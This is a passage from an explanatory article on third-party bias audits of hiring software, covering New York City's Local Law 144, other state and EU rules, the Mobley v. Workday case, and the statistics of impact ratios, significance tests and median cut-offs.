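# Third-party audits of hiring algorithms: how they are done and what they should measure

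## What is a third-party audit of a hiring system?

A third-party audit of a hiring system is an evaluation of software that scores, ranks, classifies or rejects job applicants. The auditor is independent of both the vendor that built the software and the employer that uses it. Auditors usually look for bias. Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues (2024), in *Bias audit laws*, describe the audits that legislators have begun to require as "third-party adverse impact analyses", in which an outsider compares how often the software lets through applicants of different races and sexes. New York City has enforced such a requirement, Local Law 144, since July 2023.

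Since the start of 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in job postings any use of AI to recruit or screen candidates, which gives an unusually direct measure of how common these tools are. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that 9% of Ontario postings mentioned AI in October 2025 and 28% did in May 2026. Some of those postings only ask for AI skills, which probably explains much of the earlier 9%. The Hiring Lab thinks the later figure understates real use, because small firms are exempt and not every larger one complies.

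### The path of an application

Software may affect a job seeker's chances before they apply, because employers find candidates through online advertisements and searchable databases, and algorithms help determine who sees the advertisements and who appears in the search results. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites a 2019 finding by Lambrecht and Tucker that advertisements for science and engineering careers reached fewer women even though the targeting was gender-neutral. The study itself is an audit of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff look for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue. An analyst there turns an employer's requirements into filters and keywords, and the platform returns matching profiles. The available filters include sex and age, and nobody records who is left out.

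If the woman does apply, a program may read her résumé before any person does. Automation is most common in this early filtering, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*, which reports on an inquiry by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Some screening programs apply a rule that a person wrote, such as requiring a licence. Others use a statistical model trained on past résumés, and newer ones send the text to a language model.

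Applicants may next record a video interview or take an online test, which is scored by software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies one vendor of such tests, pymetrics, using its records of about 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 games intended to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees were used to train it. Pymetrics kept game results for 330 days and reused them if the applicant applied for another job it screened for within that time.

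The employer then receives the scores in a format that varies. Some pymetrics clients saw two categories, others a red, yellow and green display, and others five tiers.

Formally, a person makes the decision and the software only advises, but how far this holds in practice depends a good deal on how many people apply. The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, and the models declined to recommend 41.8% of them on average. Bommasani and colleagues count those as rejections, since no recruiter could read every application. With fewer applicants, the software's output can serve as actual advice. They cite earlier work in which candidates from the bottom half of a ranking still reached the shortlist 18–31% of the time.

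Employers do not always know whether a human is making their hiring decisions. For *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026), the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers and concluded that many were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Most had believed that their tools only supported decisions, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The ICO relied on voluntary conversations and inspected nothing, but employers who volunteer are probably among the more careful ones. An auditor who accepts the client's word that "a human always decides" may therefore misjudge which stage matters.

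### Who does the testing, and what they can see

Knowledge of a hiring system is usually split between the company that built the model and the company that uses it. This limits even internal review, in which an organisation examines its own system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) points out that *SMACTR*, a well-known framework for such reviews by Raji and colleagues, assumes that reviewers can read design documents and question the engineers. A vendor's staff can do this, but an employer that bought its tool often cannot. Barcelona Activa, for example, had no access to TalentClue's matching logic, the weights it gives to different signals, or any fairness tests the vendor may have run.

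Vendors also test their own products. They have the model and the scores from every client, and they choose what to publish. Researchers at pymetrics pooled all its applications and found no group differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US law. Other vendors have offered less evidence. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2020 review of 18 assessment vendors by Raghavan and colleagues, who found that the vendors varied widely in how they validated their tools and how much attention they paid to adverse impact.

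The contract determines what a paid independent auditor can see. *Access Denied* (2025) sets out the usual terms for the types of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights, and with grey-box access, only part of it. "Outside-the-box" access covers documentation, methods and the developer's own evaluations. An auditor may have one type of access without another.

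The access an auditor gets limits what they can establish. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of the company's models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The researchers could not observe what happened to applicants once employers were using the models, a limit that Bommasani and colleagues note in static audits of this kind. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy and found that 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men reached the shortlist for full-time jobs. She could not tell whether the candidate pool, the platform or the analysts had produced the gap, because the platform's logic was secret and the agency had kept no record of its analysts' searches.

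The Bommasani study fits none of the usual categories. The vendor handed over its data and gave up any right to edit or veto the research, though the researchers signed non-disclosure agreements about proprietary information. They could examine each job separately and rerun the models on people who had never applied, and they found adverse impact in some jobs that the vendor's pooled figures had not revealed. Even with this access, they had no record of race for almost 60% of applicants.

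Auditors can also test a hiring system from outside, without permission. In a correspondence test, researchers send employers invented applications that differ in one feature, typically a name that suggests a race or sex, and compare the replies. The largest such study sent 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. This method tests the real system, including the people in it, and no vendor can prepare for it. But rejections come without an explanation, so the researchers cannot tell whether a model or a recruiter was responsible.

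Outsiders have one other source of data, the records that people have a legal right to demand from companies that hold data about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) relied on this right to study Uber's pay algorithm, and rejected applicants could in principle pool their records in the same way. Companies can also pressure outsiders to stop. *Access Denied* mentions that the research group AlgorithmWatch abandoned an investigation of Instagram's algorithms under pressure from Meta. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that no single party can see all of a complex AI system, and this is true of hiring tools.

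### Intentional discrimination and adverse impact

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination against applicants. The first, intentional discrimination or disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of race, sex, age or another protected trait. Hilliard and colleagues report that the tutoring company iTutorGroup configured its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a lawsuit by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws. Proving this kind of discrimination takes little statistical analysis, because someone wrote the rule and anyone with access to the settings can read it.

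Adverse impact, also called disparate impact, requires no such rule. It means that a protected group has a substantially lower selection rate (the share of its applicants who move forward), whatever the employer intended. Hilliard and colleagues cite a résumé screener that Amazon trained on ten years of applications, mostly from men. The model marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", although nobody had instructed it to. Amazon noticed this and scrapped the tool before using it.

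Deliberate and unintended discrimination can look the same to an auditor. If an analyst in Barcelona had deliberately filtered candidates by sex, but there was no log of the filters, an auditor would see only a gap in shortlisting rates.

Such gaps have mattered legally since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which the Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Duke Power required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the company could still be liable under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

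In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies turned this principle into the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, as codified by the EEOC (2024), a selection procedure with adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it, normally with evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. Employers should keep records of impact by race and sex. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually don't expect the employer to examine or validate its individual parts.

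The legal role of selection rates explains a lot about modern audits. An employer must justify a test if selection rates differ between groups, but if they don't, the inquiry usually ends before anyone asks whether the test is any good. In a lawsuit, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. Selection rates are also the easiest figures to get, since an auditor can calculate them from counts of who applied and who advanced, without seeing the model.

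The federal government no longer accepts this framework. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion calling the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. The office said that unequal results should create liability only when they indicate a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that aptitude tests and similar procedures are presumed to be job-related. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders have replied that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. By October, the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

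The effect on audits will probably be smaller than this suggests. A Justice Department opinion cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote adverse impact into Title VII in 1991. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that liability for adverse impact will outlast the guidelines and that employers should keep monitoring for it. New York's audit requirement is city law and does not depend on the guidelines either. However, employers now face much less federal pressure to check for adverse impact.

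### What each party wants from an audit

A vendor wants an audit result it can show customers without revealing how its model works. It may also face liability itself. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant who says Workday's screening software repeatedly rejected him sued Workday instead of the employers, and in July 2024 the court let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

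Employers want an audit to protect them if someone sues, and some also want to know whether the tool is worth its price. A table of selection rates helps in a lawsuit but gives them almost no information about the tool's value.

Auditors want access and want to be hired again. Clients can also limit an audit's scope through the conditions of their funding. In Barcelona, these conditions confined the audit to bias and fairness, although the preliminary review had flagged possible privacy and governance risks. Galdón-Clavell, who works at the audit firm Eticas, argues from her results that yearly audits are too infrequent and that employers should monitor their systems continuously, with independent firms available to help. This would mean more work for firms like hers, but her argument has some support, because the shortlisting gap between men and women in her data shrank from about 6.5 percentage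 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

Regulators need figures they can compare across companies and use in enforcement. The ICO wants employers to recognise when they are making automated decisions, tell candidates, and monitor for bias.

Applicants have the most at stake but usually no say in the audit. They want to know whether this tool, at this employer, gave people like them a fair chance at the job. To answer that question, Gerchick and Akselrod of the American Civil Liberties Union call for auditors independent of the vendor and employer, data that reflect how the employer uses the tool, results broken down by age and disability as well as race and sex, and publication of the audit. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm, because it may make a discriminatory system look legitimate.

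An audit report can satisfy the vendor and the employer without giving the applicant any useful information. It might show equal selection rates across groups for a tool that picks people more or less at random, or average the results of dozens of employers and so hide those of the one that rejected her. It might also omit a bias that no law yet mentions, such as a language model's tendency to favor résumés it wrote. What must an audit measure for its results to be useful to an applicant or an employer?

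## What does the law require an audit to contain?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an outside party audit their hiring tools. Colorado, California, Illinois, New Jersey and the European Union also regulate these tools, but none requires an outside audit. New York's law is therefore the closest thing to a legal definition of an audit, and it requires fairly little.

### Which tools New York covers

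New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. It covers such software only if it produces a score, classification or recommendation that the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, later narrowed both parts of this definition.

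Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, the law covers a hiring tool only if a computer chose at least some of the inputs and how much each one counts. It does not cover a filter that a recruiter wrote by hand, such as one that rejects everyone without a driving licence, but it probably covers a language model that ranks résumés.

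The rules also limit "substantially assist or replace" to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer whose recruiters give equal weight to a software score, an interview and a reference therefore needs no audit, even though the score affects every decision.

The law covers screening at any stage, but only of people who have applied for a specific job. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers don't need an audit to search a résumé bank or invite people to apply, so Barcelona Activa's searches on TalentClue would probably fall outside the law. The law also applies only if the job is based at an office in the city at least part of the time, the job is remote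 but attached to an office in the city, or an employment agency located in the city is using the tool.

### What a New York audit must contain

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor must calculate each group's selection or scoring rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. The groups come from the EEO-1, a federal form employers use to report the make-up of their workforce. Auditors compare results by sex, by seven racial and ethnic categories, and by combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women and white men. The law doesn't require them to examine age or disability.

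An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still report the group's size and rate. The auditor must also report how many people were left out because their sex or race was unknown.

The number of people left out of an audit can be large, because auditors are not allowed to infer race or sex, for example from names, and many applicants don't state them. The vendor pymetrics had no record of race for almost 60% of applicants. With that much data missing, an audit can omit most of the people the tool assessed and still comply with the law.

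An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of real applicants whom the tool assessed. These records can come from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Any other data count as test data, which are allowed only when there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit. The department has not defined that phrase or set any requirements for test data, but the published summary must explain where the test data came from.

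New York City's rules list the calculations an audit must include, but neither they nor Local Law 144 itself sets a minimum impact ratio. The department confirms that no result obliges an employer to do anything. In one of the rules' worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. It might still lose a discrimination case, because the law does not limit applicants' other rights to sue.

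Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit that gives its date, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each group. The employer may link to a summary on another website. The summary must stay up for six months after the employer last uses the tool.

Employers must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that lists the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

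Independence has a fairly narrow meaning. An auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, must not be employed by the vendor or the employer during the audit, and must not have a material financial interest in either. The vendor can still hire the auditor and organise the data. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. One person who commented on the draft rules, published on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, warned that auditing is an industry with its own commercial interests and that auditors may favour large clients unless someone regulates them too. The rules on conflicts of interest don't really address this, since an auditor who owns no shares in a vendor can still want its business next year.

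The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe roughly $182,000 to $546,000 if the city found out. The city's enforcement record is poor. The employer pays the penalties, and the law does not hold the vendor responsible for the audit.

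### Where an outside audit is optional

The other regimes rely on disclosure, self-assessment or ordinary discrimination law.

| Jurisdiction | Outside audit | What the law relies on | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Compulsory, yearly | Published selection or scoring rates | July 2023 (enforcement) |
| Colorado | Not required | Notices, explanations and human review | January 2027 |
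| California | Encouraged | Testing as evidence; notices and opt-outs | October 2025; January 2027 |
| Illinois | Not required | Notice and liability for discriminatory effects | January 2026 |
| New Jersey | Not required | Existing discrimination law | Already in force |
| European Union | Not required | The provider's own assessment | August 2026, reportedly delayed to December 2027 |

Colorado has moved furthest from auditing. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to do impact assessments, but the state replaced the act before it took effect and dropped that requirement, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an employer must tell applicants that it uses an automated tool. If the employer rejects someone, it has 30 days to describe the tool's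 role in plain language. The applicant can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Unlike New York's audit, this gives an applicant an account of her own rejection. But she would learn nothing about how the tool treats other people, so she could not tell whether it disadvantages a group she belongs to. She also cannot sue under the act. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the decision to leave enforcement entirely to the attorney general.

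The attorney general's rules were still in draft in late October. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that businesses would get the final version only shortly before January 1, and asked for another twelve months (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber was not satisfied by the state's assurance that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

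One of California's two sets of rules, the Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, has been in force since October 2025. These regulations don't require testing for bias, but they make such testing, or its absence, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, along with its quality, how recent it was and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers a reason to commission a good audit and act on it, which New York's law doesn't.

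The state's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that companies must give people notice and either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. A company doesn't have to offer the opt-out or appeal for a hiring tool if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job and the tool "works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating". To rely on this exception, a company would need some evidence on both points, and an outside audit is one way to get it. Unlike New York's law, the exception requires the tool to work.

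California's privacy rules apply only when no human is meaningfully involved. To count as meaningfully involved, a reviewer must understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Colorado's threshold is much lower, since it covers any output that is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. A recruiter who gives equal weight to a score, an interview and a reference would probably be covered in Colorado but not in New York, nor under California's privacy rules if she meets those conditions.

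An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, requires employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring and prohibits uses that have a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. New Jersey's attorney general issued guidance in January 2025 that the state's existing discrimination law covers automated tools, including those an employer buys from a vendor. An employer in either state may want an audit to find out whether it is breaking the law, but neither state specifies what the audit should measure.

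The EU's AI Act classes software for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk but does not require an outside assessment of it. The provider, usually the vendor, checks its own system against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that it conforms. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only certain biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by a member state. The Act's requirements are broader than New York's and include managing risks, examining training data for possible bias, keeping technical documentation and logs, and designing the system for human oversight. Regulators can demand the provider's documents, but the Act does not require employers to publish selection rates.

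These duties were originally set to apply from August 2, 2026. Goodwin mentions a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act, and the reported new date for hiring systems is December 2027. The agreement changes the law only after the European Parliament and the Council formally adopt it, so readers can check the date in the EU's Official Journal.

### Federal law

No federal law requires an audit of hiring tools. Title VII gives employers a reason to check for adverse impact, and the Uniform Guidelines were still in effect in October 2026, although the EEOC had proposed to rescind them.

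In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and orders a review of pending federal cases that depend on it. The order does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so employers' risk now comes mainly from applicants and the states.

New York's audit depends on the federal EEO-1 form, which defines the groups that auditors compare, but not on the guidelines. If the federal government abolished the form or changed its categories, New York might have to amend its law or rules to keep the same comparisons.

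### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Some headlines from June 2026, including Hale's, appear to be about this lawsuit, although they read as if it were new.

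They came in response to a June 22 ruling that Workday must also face claims under California law. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge thought Workday's California headquarters was a sufficient basis for those claims.

The court is still deciding who can sue together and has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective action over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed those classes on November 10, 2026, and asked the judge to break up the age group. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

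Workday's arguments show how difficult it is to prove discrimination by a tool that many employers use. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. Each customer decides whether to turn a feature on and how to configure it. The plaintiffs report being rejected or hearing nothing in the same way from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and others provided contain no ages.

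A New York audit would not have filled that gap. It would have given the plaintiffs figures on race and sex, but the law does not require any on age, and the age claim is the only one in the case that thousands of people have joined so far.

### Why a vendor might test in private

If vendors can be liable for discrimination, they have more reason to find out whether their tools discriminate. Colorado's new act strengthens that reason. Courts there will divide fault between the vendor and the employer in a discrimination case, and the act voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's share, such as a customer's promise to cover the vendor's losses.

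A vendor that tests its tool and finds a problem has created evidence against itself. Colorado requires vendors to tell customers about the known limitations and risks of their tools, so a vendor that never tests has less to disclose. A good result offers little protection, because complying with Colorado's act is no defence to a discrimination claim and Local Law 144 gives an audited employer no immunity.

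A ruling in *Mobley* suggests how vendors can test their tools for bias without publishing the results. The plaintiffs wanted Workday's bias-testing data, and on May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge refused to order its release. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the data were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had also restricted access to the people who needed the tests for that purpose. The ruling does not bind other courts, but lawyers will surely notice it. Favro, in *AI Governance*, sharply contrasts it with earlier decisions on AI-related data.

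The same ruling makes it harder for outsiders to do the testing themselves. According to the employment law firm CDF Labor Law (2026), Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data because its standard contract gives the customers ownership of that data. Plaintiffs who want those records may have to seek them from each employer separately.

Keeping a test privileged also has a drawback for the vendor, because a company generally can't use a test in its defence while refusing to let the other side see it. A privileged test is therefore of little use under California's employment regulations, which reward employers for testing they can show to a court. A cautious vendor might test privately first, fix what it can, and commission an outside audit once it expects a good result. Applicants could benefit from the repairs, but the audits that vendors chose to publish would over-represent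 good results, so a clean audit would give the public less information than it appears to.

New York's compulsory audit prevents some of this, because an employer must publish the result for a covered tool even if it is bad. The employer can still avoid publishing anything by giving the score slightly less weight. Connecticut relies on liability instead. Since October 2026, employers there have been unable to use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) calls this provision the strictest of its kind in any US state. Colorado's act contains much the same provision from January. Employers in both states will have to answer for what their tools do, but no law in either state requires them to check the tools beforehand.

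## How is the impact ratio calculated, and what does it show?

New York's audits compare groups of applicants by their impact ratios. The Rules of the City of New York define two ways to measure a group's success, depending on what the tool produces.

If a tool sorts applicants, for instance into "interview" and "reject", the auditor calculates each group's selection rate:

selection rate = members of the group who move forward ÷ all members of the group who applied

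If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their selection rate is 40%.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all the applicants in the data and calculates each group's scoring rate:

scoring rate = members of the group who score above the median ÷ all members of the group who applied

The last step is the same for both:

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

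The most successful group therefore has a ratio of 1, and the four-fifths rule puts the threshold at 0.8.

Some tools fit neither formula. Auditors at BNH.AI, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mention tools that sort applicants into more than two categories without scoring them. If a tool labels people red, yellow or green, the auditor has to decide whether yellow counts as success, and that decision may change the ratio. Coarse scores can also make the ratio undefined, because nobody scores above the median if more than half the applicants get the top mark.

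### When the ratio and a significance test disagree

*Bias Audit*, a section of the Rules of the City of New York, gives two invented examples. In the first, a tool screens résumés for several employers. It selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. White applicants have the highest selection rate of any racial or ethnic group, at 412 of 797, or 51.7%. The rate for Black applicants is 170 of 390, or 43.6%, so their ratio is 0.84, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. If the tool had selected Black applicants at the same rate as White applicants, about 32 more of them would have moved forward.

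In the second example, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Hispanic applicants have the highest rate of scores above the median, at 18 of 28, or 64.3%. The rate for Black applicants is 16 of 32, or 50%. Dividing 50% by 64.3% gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule because it is below 0.8.

The ratio takes no account of chance. Even a tool that treated two groups identically would rarely produce exactly equal rates, so statisticians use a two-sample test of proportions to judge whether a gap is larger than chance would normally produce:

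z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the rate for both groups together. The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance. If there were no real difference, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about one time in twenty, and by convention such a result is called "significant".

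For the résumé screener, the gap between White and Black applicants is 8.1 percentage points and the standard error is 3.1, so z is about 2.6. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. For "culture fit", the gap between Hispanic and Black applicants is larger, at 14.3 points, but the standard error is 12.8, so z is only about 1.1. Chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The résumé screener passes the four-fifths rule even though its gap is probably real, while "culture fit" fails the rule with a gap that could easily be due to chance.

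The two standards give different results because the test, unlike the ratio, depends on the number of applicants. If the rates stayed the same, ten times as many applicants would raise the z for the "culture fit" gap to 3.5, and a tenth as many would lower the résumé screener's z to 0.8.

Statistical significance is also a poor standard by itself, because with enough data even a trivial gap is significant. If a tool selected 50.0% of a million men and 49.8% of a million women, z would be about 2.8, but few people would care about an impact ratio of 0.996.

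Section 1607.4 of the federal Uniform Guidelines addresses both problems. A gap within the four-fifths rule's limit can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a gap beyond that limit may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. When New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) proposed its rules, it described its calculations as consistent with that section (DCWP, 2022). But the city adopted only the ratio and doesn't require audits to include a significance test.

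A confidence interval would show both the size of a gap and the uncertainty about it. For Black applicants, the 95% interval for the impact ratio is roughly 0.74 to 0.96 with the résumé screener and 0.50 to 1.21 with "culture fit". The first interval makes it fairly clear that the tool selects Black applicants less often, though the true ratio could be on either side of 0.8. The second is compatible with a severe disadvantage or with none. An auditor could add these intervals to a New York table in one extra column, using counts the audit already requires.

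### Small groups and repeated testing

Combining sex with race or ethnicity makes some groups very small. These are comparisons from the city's two examples:

| Tool | Groups compared | Successes | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screener | Black and White applicants | 170 of 390; 412 of 797 | 0.84 | 2.6 |
| Résumé screener | Native American women and White men | 7 of 17; 215 of 412 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
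| "Culture fit" | Black and Hispanic applicants | 16 of 32; 18 of 28 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| "Culture fit" | White and Hispanic applicants | 15 of 40; 18 of 28 | 0.58 | 2.2 |
| "Culture fit" | Asian women and Hispanic men | 3 of 12; 12 of 16 | 0.33 | 2.6 |

In the résumé example, only Native American women have an impact ratio below 0.8. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90.

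A small group can also distort every other group's ratio if it has the highest rate. Among the "culture fit" applicants, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, a rate of 75% that ties with Hispanic men for the highest. Ten of the fourteen combined groups have ratios below 0.8. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, in place of someone from another group, his group's rate would have been 100% and the other thirteen groups would all have had ratios below 0.8. With groups this small, a tool that scored people at random would almost certainly give at least one group a ratio below 0.8.

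Liz O'Sullivan of the audit company Parity raised this problem in a 2022 comment to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Some groups in Parity's audits had been so small that their results were misleading, and she worried that publishing such results would suggest discrimination without real evidence.

The city addressed this problem by letting auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data. But reliability depends on the number of people in a group, and a percentage is a poor guide to that number. The résumé screener's auditor can omit the 17 Native American women, but the four men in the "culture fit" example must stay because they are 2.4% of the 168 applicants. In an audit of 100,000 people, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900, even though that is enough people to estimate a selection rate to within about two percentage points.

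The 2% rule also repeatedly excludes the same communities. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the audit firm Eticas compare the rule with New York City's 2020 census figures. Native American women make up 0.11% of the population, and women of two or more races 1.83%. They want the city to abolish the rule because it excludes people the law is supposed to protect. But abolishing it would bring back the unreliable ratios that worried O'Sullivan. A minimum number of applicants and confidence intervals would probably address both concerns better.

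Testing many groups also makes false positives more likely. A full New York audit makes twenty comparisons: one sex with the other, six racial or ethnic categories with the highest-rated category, and thirteen combinations of sex and race or ethnicity with the highest-rated combination. At the usual 5% level, a tool that treated everyone alike would still produce about one statistically significant gap per audit. The number would probably be somewhat higher, because the auditor picks the comparison group for having the highest rate.

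The standard precaution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With twenty comparisons, a gap would need a z of about 3.0 to be significant, and none in the table above reaches that. Even if the auditor counted only the six racial comparisons, the gap between Black and White applicants in the résumé example would narrowly miss the threshold. That seems too strict for a comparison that any US auditor would have chosen in advance. It would be more sensible to investigate that gap and be more skeptical of isolated results from tiny groups.

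Repeat applicants can make results look more certain than they are. The BNH.AI auditors found that some people had applied for dozens of positions at one organisation. The test of proportions treats each application as independent, but a tool may well give the same person the same result each time, as pymetrics could when it reused applicants' game results. If everyone applied for four jobs and always got the same result, z would be twice as large as if they had each applied once, even though the auditor would have no new information.

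The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, asked the city how many historical records a "statistically significant" audit needs, in a letter published in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). The city's phrase is hard to interpret because statistical significance is a property of a measured gap, not of an audit.

A reasonable interpretation is that an audit should have a good chance of detecting a gap that matters. If the true selection rates are 50% and 40%, a ratio of 0.8, an auditor needs about 390 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rates are 5% and 4%, the ratio is the same, but the auditor needs about 6,700 in each group. The "culture fit" example has 168 applicants in total, yet the city presents it as an ordinary audit using historical data.

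### Why the median can mislead

For a tool that gives scores, New York's method in effect calculates the impact ratio as if the employer accepted the top half of applicants, but many employers accept far fewer.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the employer interviews the top-scoring 5%, or 100 people. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve centred on 50, but the men's are slightly more spread out, with a standard deviation of 11 against 9 for the women. Half of each group scores above 50, so the women's impact ratio at that score is 1.00. But an applicant needs about 66.5 to get an interview. Around 67 men and only 33 women reach that score, so the women's impact ratio for interviews is about 0.5.

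The same thing happens if one group scores a little lower on average. If the women's scores have the same spread as the men's but average a fifth of a standard deviation less, 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, giving a ratio of 0.85, which passes. Among the top 5%, the ratio is about 0.66, because a small shift in a bell curve makes a proportionally larger difference at its tail.

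Researchers have found the problem in real hiring data, although with a much less selective employer. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers at the audit company Holistic AI, analysed records of 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten scoring models. The company accepted candidates who scored at least 50 out of 100. The researchers calculated impact ratios at that cut-off and at the median, and checked each model by sex and by ethnicity, twenty checks in all.

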